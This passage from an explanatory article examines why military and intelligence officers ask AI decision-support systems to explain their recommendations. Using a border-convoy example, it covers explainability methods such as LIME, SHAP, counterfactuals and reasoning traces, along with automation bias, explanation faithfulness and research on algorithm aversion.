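# Refusing to act on unexplained machine recommendations: the "show me your homework" standard for AI decisions

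## What it means to ask a machine for its working

"Show me your homework" is an informal name for a standard that people responsible for decisions often apply to artificial intelligence. They will not act on a machine's conclusion until they can see how the machine reached it, or at least why they should believe it. Much of the discussion comes from armed forces and intelligence agencies, where an error can kill people and someone must later explain the decision. An *account* is anything someone offers in reply to this demand, such as a list of sources, an argument, a step-by-step text, or an explanation produced after the event.

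Suppose a headquarters near a border runs a system that combines drone imagery, intercepted radio traffic and patrol reports. The system forecasts that a supply convoy will cross the border by the northern road within 48 hours, and recommends moving an infantry company onto that road from the town it is guarding. The duty officer has the authority to order the move. If she orders it and no convoy comes, she will have left the town unguarded for two days for nothing, but if she keeps the company in place and the convoy comes, the supplies will get through. She asks her staff how the system arrived at its forecast.

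Practitioners have a shorthand for her question, but it is not a term of law or doctrine, and the phrase has no traceable first use. Near variants turn up in trade writing. Ultra I&C's *The future of military AI is supervision, not manual control*, a vendor's blog post, has "AI needs to show its work in a way operators can use". The closest official wording is "Explainability and Traceability", one of six principles for military AI that the allies endorsed in 2021 and that NATO listed again in its 2024 strategy. In the text printed in Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the principle requires that applications be "appropriately understandable and transparent". That is a requirement on the software and on how people develop and use it. An officer who will not move her company until she has seen the working is following a stricter rule, and one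 of her own. (Intelligence analysts, by contrast, do have written rules about showing theirs.)

The homework comparison is a little misleading. A teacher who asks for the working usually has the right answer already and wants to know whether the pupil can do the next problem. The officer doesn't have the right answer, and she wants the working because it is one of the few things she can inspect before the 48 hours are up. A right answer can also come without any working. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Changing Assignments for GenAI*, a lecturer describes a colleague who put an exercise on searching a computer drive to genai.mil, the US military's portal for generative AI. The exercise included an instruction to show all calculations, but the tool gave the correct answer without any. The lecturer adds that generative AI had made arithmetic errors when staff used it to total exam grades,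 so a reader who saw only the answer to the exercise could not tell whether it was right.

### What kind of system gives the advice

The software in the convoy case is a *decision-support system*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses this term for computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform a human decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, find "no single, clean definition" of the AI versions in the literature, so they describe them by six functions. Such a system takes in data of many kinds, generates information suited to the particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its knowledge base with other users, and exchanges data directly with existing systems. The automation matters to the officer's question because, if the system has already drafted the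 movement order, she can approve it in a moment, while her staff may need half the night to find out where the forecast came from.

These systems are in wide use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who trace the spread of the Maven Smart System, report that 20 people in a US Army corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it. A Pentagon strategy described by Defense One (2026) includes a project to bring AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, into battle management from campaign planning onwards. The rules have not kept up with these developments. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, nominates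 targets or ranks courses of action. Much therefore depends on the officer when a system only recommends an action, such as moving a company. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College publication, treats when commanders should trust such systems' conclusions as the central challenge, and not only a technical one.

### Why there may be no working to show

Whether her staff can answer her depends on how engineers built the system. In the 1980s the US military fielded two air-defence systems, Aegis on ships and Patriot on land, that incorporated *expert systems*, programs made up of rules that people wrote. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes one Aegis setting that labels a radar contact friend, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, course and response to an electronic identification query. A convoy forecaster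 in the same style might contain the rule "if more than thirty fuel trucks stand within twenty kilometres of the crossing, and the bridge is open, then warn". The officer could read that rule and dispute it, perhaps because thirty trucks are normal at harvest time.

A *neural network* is a long calculation and contains no such sentence. The imagery and reports go in as numbers. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in a common design turns any negative sum into zero. The results feed the next layer of units, and the last layer produces an output such as a probability of 0.8 that a convoy will cross. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs the network on past cases, measures how far each output is from the known result, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction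 that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the forecasts become accurate enough to use.

This is what people mean when they call such a system a *black box*. Its developers can print out every weight, but no single weight means "fuel trucks near the bridge". The network may spread that pattern over thousands of weights, each of which may serve other patterns too. Nicholas Carroll writes in *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2026), an essay in The Forge, a publication of the Australian Department of Defence, that there is no line of code saying "if X then do Y". Engineers can add methods to estimate which inputs, such as vehicle movements or radio emissions, most influenced a given forecast. These estimates are useful to the officer, but they don't give her a rule she could read.

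The officer gets a different kind of reply if the headquarters system includes a *language model*, a neural network that calculates from all the text so far which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. The program adds one and repeats the calculation. Developers then train the model further so that its continuations answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. The officer can type her question and might receive a paragraph explaining that fuel trucks have been gathering at a depot since Tuesday, that engineers have reopened the northern bridge, and that the last two times both things happened, a convoy crossed within two days. Many current models also generate explanatory text like this, called a *reasoning trace*, before they give an answer. Since the model calculates each new word from everything already written, the steps in the trace can influence the answer.

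The paragraph is far easier to read than a table of weights, and the officer can check much of it, for instance by having somebody look at the depot. But the old expert system's rule about thirty trucks would itself have produced the warning, whereas the paragraph is further output from the same kind of opaque calculation. If a separate network made the forecast and the language model only put it into words, the explanation is even further removed from the forecast. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) warns that an explanation may be plausible and comforting yet bear little resemblance to the computation behind the advice. Even if the officer confirms that the trucks are there, she cannot tell from the paragraph whether they had anything to do with the forecast.

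### Two ways to go wrong

*Reliance* means letting the machine's output determine what one does. The officer relies on the system if she moves the company because of the forecast. Suppose that moving is right if the convoy comes and wrong if it does not. There are then four possible outcomes.

| | She moves the company | She leaves it in the town |
|---|---|---|
| **The convoy comes** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: she rejected a right recommendation |
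| **No convoy comes** | Overreliance: she accepted a wrong recommendation | Appropriate reliance: she rejected a wrong recommendation |

Refusing therefore carries its own risk, although people tend to think of it as the cautious choice because the company stays where it was and nobody has done anything. If a convoy then gets through, that is as much a result of her decision as an unguarded town would have been.

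Whether the officer relies on the system too much or too little can be judged only over many decisions, not from one night. A 2025 report from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question whose uncertainty nobody can fully eliminate. Even if the system's probabilities are exactly right, two in every ten convoys it rates at 0.8 will fail to appear, and an officer who moved her company on those nights did not reason badly.

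One error may also do more harm than the other. Suppose leaving the town unguarded for nothing does one unit of harm and letting the convoy through does four. If the probability of a convoy is *p*, the average harm is 4*p* from staying put and 1 − *p* from moving, so moving is better whenever *p* is above one fifth. A forecast of 0.8 is well above that threshold, and even 0.3 would be enough. But if the true figure is nearer 0.1, the company should stay, so the officer needs to find out whether the 0.8 is credible, and an account is one way to do that.

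*Automation bias* is the habit of following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to overreliance. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, as the officer would if she moved the company without reading a patrol's report that the bridge had collapsed. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when a convoy is allowed to cross by the southern road although nobody has looked at the southern imagery for a week.

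Kahn and colleagues also give real examples of overreliance and underreliance. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people were killed. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training favoured rote drills, and the system had done well in the Gulf War a decade before. In some of the incidents a human operator still had to confirm the engagement, and did. Their example of underreliance is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, under great stress, reported a military one that was descending. This example fits only loosely, because the crew seem to have missed the system's output rather than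 weighed it and rejected it.

Both disasters involved older, rule-based systems, so opacity cannot be the whole cause of either error, though it may make both worse. Carroll, in The Forge, expects people under pressure to defer to a system that seems authoritative even when they do not understand it, and also to discard useful output from one that is too opaque or occasionally wrong. Deference may grow with time. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that people question a system less as it goes on performing quickly and consistently, which at least fits what happened to the Patriot crews.

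### Three claims inside one phrase

People who invoke the homework standard tend to conflate three claims. The first is that people refuse to act on recommendations that come without an explanation. The second is that they are right to refuse, and the third is that an explanation makes their decisions better.

The evidence for the claim about behaviour is testimony and some observation. In JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), a trade-press article, a practitioner named Druce imagines a model proposing a devastating tactic nobody has seen before, and says that without understanding the reasoning "it's kind of hard to trust". Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment exercise on a Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations, which is well short of refusing them, and slowed their decisions while they questioned the system's logic.

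The claim about duty rests on the fact that officers answer to other people. Carroll's premise is that a decision in war needs a justification that will satisfy superiors, political leaders and the public, and "the system recommended it" is a weak one. Hill and Blair argue, on the other side, that a commander who rejects every recommendation she cannot understand may lose to an enemy who does not. The CSET report gives a reason to doubt the claim about effects, which is that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

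Any of these claims can be true while another is false, as two variations on the convoy case show. Suppose the officer refuses, but the system was right in ninety of its last hundred forecasts on this border. She has behaved as the standard predicts, but she was probably wrong to refuse, given the harm a missed convoy can do. Now suppose a tired colleague is on duty instead at three in the morning, and approves the move with one click without reading the report about the collapsed bridge. The colleague should have refused but did not.

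Suppose the officer gets the account she asked for. The paragraph about the fuel trucks is fluent and every fact in it is true, but the trucks are there for the harvest and no convoy is coming. Reading it persuades her to move the company, which she would otherwise have kept in the town, so the account makes her decision worse. She may still have been right to insist on one if she owes the townspeople a reason for leaving them unguarded that they could examine and dispute.

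The reverse can also happen. Suppose the account shows that the whole forecast rests on one informant, and her staff know that this informant has sold false reports before. She keeps the company where it is, which is the kind of result the account's advocates hope for. But she should not necessarily refuse whenever an account is missing. If the convoy is two hours from the border, the system has a good record and no account can be produced in time, insisting on one could be the worse mistake.

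Each claim needs different evidence. Watching officers at work can show whether they refuse to act on unexplained recommendations. Learning whether accounts help requires comparing decisions made with and without them. Whether the officer ought to refuse depends partly on the results of those comparisons and partly on what she owes the people the decision affects, which experiments can't measure.

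## What can count as showing the work

The officer's staff could give her any of at least five things as the work behind the forecast: a list of sources, an argument, a reasoning trace, a description of what happens inside the network, or a statement of how far to trust the forecast. Each answers a different question, and people who ask for "an explanation" seldom say which one they want.

### Five replies to the officer

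Provenance is the record of which sources and data the forecast rests on.

> A drone pass over the depot at 14:10 on Tuesday showed 41 fuel trucks. A patrol reported at 06:30 on Wednesday that the northern bridge had reopened. Radio intercepts from Monday to Wednesday showed that traffic between the depot and the border had risen by half.

The officer can use this to see how old each report is, send somebody back to the depot, and notice if two reports come from the same informant. She can't tell how the system got from three reports to a probability of 0.8, or whether it also had a fourth report that supported the opposite conclusion.

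A justification is an argument that the forecast is true, or that the move is wise.

> The enemy's forward units need fuel this week. The southern road is too soft for loaded trucks and the northern bridge has just reopened, so a convoy will have to come over the northern bridge.

If she knows that the southern road dried out on Monday, she can rebut this argument. But Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, distinguishes justification from explanation, because an argument that a decision is good need not describe how anyone reached it. Her intelligence sergeant could have written this justification without opening the software. It also supports only the forecast, and moving the company requires another argument about the town.

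The language model's reasoning trace might look like this.

> The number of trucks at the depot has risen from 12 to 41. This could be the harvest, but harvest trucks usually leave by evening and these have stayed. The bridge is open. Both signs preceded the last two crossings. There is no recent imagery of the southern road. The estimated probability of a crossing is 0.8.

The trace contains an alternative (the harvest), the reason for dismissing it, and a gap in the evidence. She can follow up on all three, but she still can't tell whether the 0.8 depended on any of those steps.

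An explanation of the mechanism describes what inside the network produced the output.

One group of units responds to parked fuel trucks. When engineers suppress only that group, the forecast falls from 0.80 to 0.30.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a question that takes two steps. They drew a graph of the model's internal features, which suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". To test this, they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap confirmed what had only been a hypothesis. The researchers had to build the graph on a second model, trained to imitate the first and easier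 to interpret, and each prompt took a great deal of human work. No duty officer will get this kind of evidence within 48 hours, and if she did, she would know that the forecast depends on the trucks, but not whether the trucks mean a convoy.

The last kind of reply is a statement of confidence.

> The probability of a convoy is 0.8. A convoy followed 39 of the last 50 forecasts near this value on this border. The system has had no imagery of the southern road for a week.

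This tells her how far she can rely on the forecast, but not the reasons for it. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary of research by IBM, universities and British and American defence laboratories, treats such information as half of what a user needs. The software should reveal both what it knows and what it does not know, particularly in operations where enemies keep changing their methods. The sentence about the southern road is arguably more useful to the officer than the 0.8, since she can act on it by sending a drone.

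### Scoring the inputs

Engineers rarely trace a mechanism the way Lindsey and colleagues did. More often they change the network's inputs and record how the output changes, without examining the network's internals. The result is a post-hoc explanation. The most common form is *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to the output.

Suppose the forecasting network has three inputs: the fuel trucks, the news that the bridge has reopened, and the heavier radio traffic. An engineer can switch off any input by replacing it with its quiet-day value (a few trucks, no news of the bridge, ordinary radio traffic), and can rerun the forecast for each of the eight combinations of inputs switched on or off.

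| Inputs left on | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Trucks | 0.30 |
| Bridge | 0.20 |
| Radio | 0.30 |
| Trucks and bridge | 0.70 |
| Trucks and radio | 0.40 |
| Bridge and radio | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The bridge alone adds nothing and the trucks alone add 0.10, but together they add 0.50. Any method that gives each input a single score has to divide that joint effect between them, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it.

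*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the network on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. If each switched-off input cuts a copy's weight to a third, the best-fitting sum for the table gives the trucks 0.40, the bridge 0.30 and the radio traffic 0.10, with a starting value of −0.025. These add up to 0.775, slightly below the real forecast. With hundreds of inputs, nobody can run every combination, so LIME samples some of them and reports only the few inputs that matter most.

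SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing joint winnings among players. It starts with every input off, at 0.20, and switches the inputs on one at a time, recording how much each raises the forecast. Since the order matters, it repeats this for all six possible orders and takes the average. The trucks add 0.10 in the three orders where they come before the bridge and 0.50 in the three where they come after it, which averages 0.30. The bridge adds nothing in three orders and 0.40 in the other three, which averages 0.20, and the radio traffic always adds 0.10. This time the total is exact, since 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80.

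In general, if there are *M* inputs and *f*(*S*) is the output with only the set *S* switched on, the score of input *i* is

Σ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Full SHAP fills in a switched-off input from many past cases and averages the results, where the example uses one quiet day. The number of combinations doubles with each new input and passes a million at twenty, so in practice the software estimates the scores.

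Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division satisfies all three of the following conditions. The scores must add up to the output, an absent input must score nothing, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings break the first condition or the third, as the 0.775 illustrates. This is a good argument for using SHAP to divide an output among its inputs, and Shapley values remain one of the most popular approaches to explanation in machine learning, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). But the scores aren't easy to use, because an officer who reads "trucks: 0.30" can't tell that the trucks would have counted for only 0.10 without the bridge.

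The scores can still expose a bad model that passes its tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it got 94% of its test posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, which didn't have the newsgroup headers.

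### Heat-maps, near misses, precedents and citations

A *saliency map* does for an image what LIME and SHAP do for a short list of inputs. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and it colours the pixels with the largest effects. In the convoy case, it might colour the depot red. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) recommend treating such a heat-map as a claim about what mattered, which engineers can test by erasing the highlighted parts and checking whether the output changes. A map shows where the network responded but not what it responded to, so red over the depot could mean the trucks or the churned mud around them.

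Background like this can cause a network to misclassify an image. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. LIME, which analyzes patches of an image instead of the individual pixels used in a saliency map, highlighted the snow.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the output to change. The engineer chooses a target output and searches for the smallest change to the inputs that produces it. Given the harms assumed in the convoy case, moving the company stops being worthwhile when the probability falls to 0.20. In the table of eight forecasts, no change to a single input lowers it that far. Without the news of the bridge, it would still be 0.40. The smallest sufficient change is to return both the trucks and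 the radio traffic to their quiet-day levels, which gives 0.20. The officer can use this to decide which two reports to check again. However, the explanation describes the network and not the enemy, so someone who wanted to draw her company out of the town could raise the forecast by parking empty trucks at the depot and sending meaningless radio messages.

In *explanation by example*, the software finds the past cases whose internal representations in the network are closest to the present one's and shows them with their outcomes, such as "12 March, 38 trucks, bridge open, convoy crossed after 31 hours." Officers already reason from precedent, so the form is familiar. But the network may place the 12 March case close to the present one because of something irrelevant to convoys, such as the angle of the sun. DAIS found that users preferred examples for images, audio and sensor data and preferred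 LIME for text, but this doesn't show which users made better decisions.

*Retrieval with citations* is the usual way to get provenance from a language model. A program splits the headquarters' reports into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the officer types a question, the program converts that too, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. Her staff can then check each sentence against the patrol report it cites. They need to do this because the model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of the text, and the cited report may not support the sentence. The search can also miss the one report that contradicts all the others.

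### Why this rather than that

None of these methods determines which facts the officer should hear, and Miller thinks most researchers in the field have decided that by intuition. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The finding he stresses most is that why-questions are *contrastive*. People ask why something happened rather than something else they had expected, even when they don't mention the alternative. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*.

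What counts as an answer depends on the foil, the alternative that the person asking has in mind. Miller imagines software that sorts pictures of arthropods. A full explanation of why it labelled a picture a beetle would have to cover the animal's legs, eyes, wings and lack of a sting, but its six legs are enough to explain why the software chose beetle rather than spider.

Suppose the officer wants to know why the system expects the convoy on the northern road rather than the southern one. The trucks have the highest score under both LIME and SHAP, but they would have gathered at the depot whichever road the enemy meant to use, so they don't explain the choice of road. The reopened bridge does, though its score is lower. If she wants to know why the system expects the convoy within 48 hours rather than next week, the bridge may not help, and she may need the radio traffic instead. A list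 of factors ranked by score is in the wrong order for both questions.

Miller reports that Lipton's argument goes further. A designer who doesn't know the foil might take "why P?" to mean "why P rather than not P?", but answering that requires every cause of P, which Miller calls "not so useful". Miller therefore thinks that a listener given a complete list of causes still has to build an explanation from it. It would be better to find out what she had expected instead of P, and her answer would also show which part of the system's behaviour she doesn't understand.

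Miller's sources, however, are about how people explain things to each other, so they support a view about which explanations come naturally, not about which ones lead to good decisions. Some of the philosophers he cites deny that every why-question has a foil, and hold that people who are merely curious want the plain causal story. The long list can also tell people things they didn't know to ask about, a use that Miller's argument leaves out. An officer who asks only about north and south will get an answer about the bridge, and may never learn that the whole forecast depends on one informant.

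### Persuasive and false, true and useless

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An account is *plausible* if it convinces its readers, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output.

Suppose the headquarters owns one drone with an especially good camera and, for two years, has sent it up only when somebody already expected a convoy. A network trained on those images could learn to recognise the camera, and it would forecast convoys well while the habit lasted. When the officer asks for an explanation, the language model attached to the system writes about fuel trucks and the bridge. The trucks are there, the bridge is open, and any logistics officer would find the explanation sensible, but it is a false account of where the 0.8 came from. If someone sends the good drone to photograph a flood, the system will forecast a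 convoy. Real models have learned this sort of shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues mention medical data in which a patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

An account of a machine's decision can be true and still close to useless. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a training game for US Army company commanders. After a mission, the player can click on a simulated soldier and choose questions from a menu. The answers are faithful because they come from a log of what the software did. One answer might be that the platoon's mission is to clear a building, first by securing the perimeter and then by assaulting. But a trainee can't find out why the perimeter comes first, because the programmers encoded the order of the steps without the reason for it.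 The developers also removed the questions about squads and smaller teams, partly because the answers had revealed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. Faithful accounts can embarrass the people who build a system, which gives them some incentive to offer less faithful ones.

Readers can't tell whether an account is faithful to the model just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this wouldn't need the account. Better decisions don't prove that an account is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat-map that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the map highlighted words, and would make better decisions, although every map was false. Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any account short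 enough to read leaves something out, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. Researchers still use different proxies for this, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

How faithful the account must be depends on what the officer wants it for. If her staff can confirm that the enemy is short of fuel and has only one usable road, the argument holds tonight however the network reached its recommendation. But only a faithful account will help her know when the system will fail. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case of all in that situation.

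### DARPA's programme and what came after it

In May 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched its Explainable AI programme, the largest military attempt to produce such accounts. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 paper by Gunning and Aha, describes the aim as letting end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. It gives two examples of such users. One is an intelligence analyst whose software flags items in a mass of video and text, often wrongly, and who must decide which to report. The other is an operator who sends out autonomous vehicles and must decide which missions to give them next.

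Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. Some teams altered neural networks so that they learned more explainable features, and others used models that people can read directly. A third approach was to experiment on a closed model from outside, as LIME does. The premise was that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrated this with a graph they labelled "notional", so it should not be read as a measurement.

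The plan was to have people do a task under four conditions: with the new system and its explanations, with the same system and no explanations, with partial explanations, and with an ordinary state-of-the-art system that provided none. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and comparing it with the ordinary system shows whether making a model explainable reduces its performance. The evaluators would record whether users were satisfied, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Measuring these separately matters because a user can be delighted with an explanation and still perform worse.

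The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018. The programme ran until 2021, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, and Gunning and three co-authors published a retrospective that year. The programme's choice of audience is still open to dispute. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design and repair a system, while those who deploy it need above all to predict how it will behave. The newsgroup classifier fits Wood's view, since the discovery about "Posting" showed its builders what to fix. The counterfactual about the trucks and the radio fits it less well, because the officer could use it that night.

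DARPA's teams built a model that produced a label or an action, and then a separate interface to explain it. Language models have since made it possible to produce the answer and the explanation together, in whatever form the user requests. The officer can type "why not the southern road?" and get a contrastive reply in seconds, which is much of what Miller wanted. But LIME and SHAP suit models that output a single number, and are awkward to apply to one that reads forty pages and writes three. There is also no guarantee that the fluent reply reflects how the model reached its answer.

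The *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is an attempt to get fluent text about the mechanism itself. Engineers train one copy of a language model to describe an internal state of the original in English, and a second copy to reconstruct that state from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original state. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the states. Šekrst and Geld object that this rewards descriptions for identifying a state, which a description can do while being wrong about what the state does.

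The descriptions have still been useful. Some of them indicated that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. That led the researchers to a fault in the training data, where translated prompts were paired with untranslated responses. They could see the fault in the data, so they didn't have to rely on the descriptions alone.

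## Why people decline advice they cannot follow

Suppose the duty officer asks how the system arrived at its forecast, nobody can tell her, and she leaves the company in the town. She may have refused for some reason other than being unable to follow the reasoning, even though that seems to be why and she might say so herself. She may have seen the system forecast a convoy last week that never came. She may be worried mainly about the inquiry that would follow an attack on the unguarded town. Or she may think that the system is usually right but that tonight is an exception, because the enemy has just replaced the commander across the border.

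An officer with any of these worries could ask how the machine reached its recommendation, which is a respectable question and easier to put to her staff than "what will happen to me if this goes wrong?" So we can't tell from her question why she refused. To find out, someone would have to change one thing about her situation and see whether she still refused.

| Cause of the refusal | What should remove it | What should make little difference |
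|---|---|---|
| She doesn't understand the system | A description of how it works | Figures for its accuracy |
| She has seen it make a mistake | Keeping its past mistakes out of her sight | A description of how it works |
| She fears blame | An order from above, or a decision that nobody will review | Becoming privately convinced that the forecast is right |
| She thinks her case is an exception | A chance to correct the forecast for what she knows | More evidence that the system is right on average |

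Most of the evidence comes from research on *algorithm aversion*, which means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Algorithms often are more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Much of this research used simple statistical formulas, so its findings may not apply to language models.

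### Feeling that one understands

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared software with people at predicting what someone else will find funny, a task that ought to favour people. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, a blog post that quotes Forbes on the study. The software predicted people's tastes better than strangers, friends or family did, yet people were averse to relying on it. Yeomans and colleagues trace part of this aversion to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand, although few people could explain how they know what makes their husband laugh.

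The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had described a likely source of it in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing a step-by-step explanation of how a device works, people rated their understanding lower. They had mistaken their familiarity with a device for knowledge of its mechanism, and noticed only when they tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was weaker for plain facts such as the capitals of countries, probably because people can tell at once whether they know a capital.

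People can think they understand another person's advice when they have only imagined the reasoning behind it. Suppose a sergeant who has served on a border for three years tells an officer that a convoy will come by the northern road. The officer knows what it is like to study a map and worry about a bridge, so she can easily imagine how he reached that conclusion. She may never ask him, and if she did, he might not be able to say how much weight he gave to the trucks. She has no such experience to help her imagine how software reached its conclusion, so she notices that she doesn't know.

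*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments on medical decisions, with 2,699 participants. In one, people rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm makes a decision, tried to explain it, and then rated their understanding again. Trying to explain it lowered their ratings more for the doctor, because they had overrated their understanding of the doctor's thinking.

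The next step was to test whether closing the gap in felt understanding would also close the gap in willingness to use the algorithm. Only some participants read a brief explanation of how the decision is made. A conference poster by Cadario (2020) gives the averages on seven-point scales.

| | Doctor | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, no explanation | 5.31 | 4.20 |
| Felt understanding, with explanation | 5.79 | 5.71 |
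| Intention to use, no explanation | 5.18 | 4.61 |
| Intention to use, with explanation | 5.32 | 5.31 |

This is good evidence that not understanding an algorithm is one reason people refuse its advice, since the explanation almost eliminated both gaps without making the algorithm more accurate. One weakness is that people only stated what they intended to do, although Cadario and colleagues later found a similar effect on real users' responses to online advertisements for a skin-cancer app. Another is that explaining what an algorithm examines also shows people that it examines sensible things, so the explanation may have made them more confident in its competence as well as helping them understand how it works.

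The result also means that the homework standard, as people usually apply it, is partly a double standard. Someone can demand an explanation from software but not from a doctor, while knowing equally little about how either decides.

### Reasons with nothing in them

If the feeling of understanding is what matters, an explanation might produce it without conveying any information. In a classic experiment reported in 1978, Ellen Langer and two colleagues had an experimenter ask people about to use a photocopier at a New York university if he or she could go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the experimenter added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the experimenter instead added "because I have to make copies", which is not a reason to go first, since everybody at a photocopier has to make copies.

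Langer and her colleagues also tried the request with twenty pages, which retellings of the study often omit. It succeeded 24% of the time without a reason, 24% with the empty reason, and 42% with the real one. The empty reason had worked for a small favour, but people seem to have noticed it was empty when the favour was large enough to be worth thinking about.

Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in 2019. They built a prototype that gave nutritional recommendations and split thirty people into three groups. One group received no explanation, one received a real explanation, and one received an empty explanation, which was phrased like a reason but had no content. The empty and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. However, with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and rating your trust in a meal planner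 is very different from acting on its advice.

An officer who reads "the system expects a convoy because its analysis of the data indicates one" will probably notice that she has learned nothing. "Because indicators from several sources exceed the warning threshold" tells her little more, but it sounds like staff work, so she might accept it at three in the morning.

Some experiments on algorithm aversion may themselves include a mild form of empty explanation. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up to their 2015 paper, told all participants that the forecasts came from "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts". This description praises the model without explaining how it works. Because every participant read it, there is no way to tell how much it raised their willingness to use the model.

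### After a visible mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues designed their 2015 experiments to isolate the effect of seeing a machine make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They had to forecast how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from information such as test scores, interview ratings and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

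Before making the forecasts that counted toward a bonus, one group watched the model make fifteen forecasts and saw how each student had actually done. Another group made fifteen forecasts of their own and saw the results. A third group saw both sets, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

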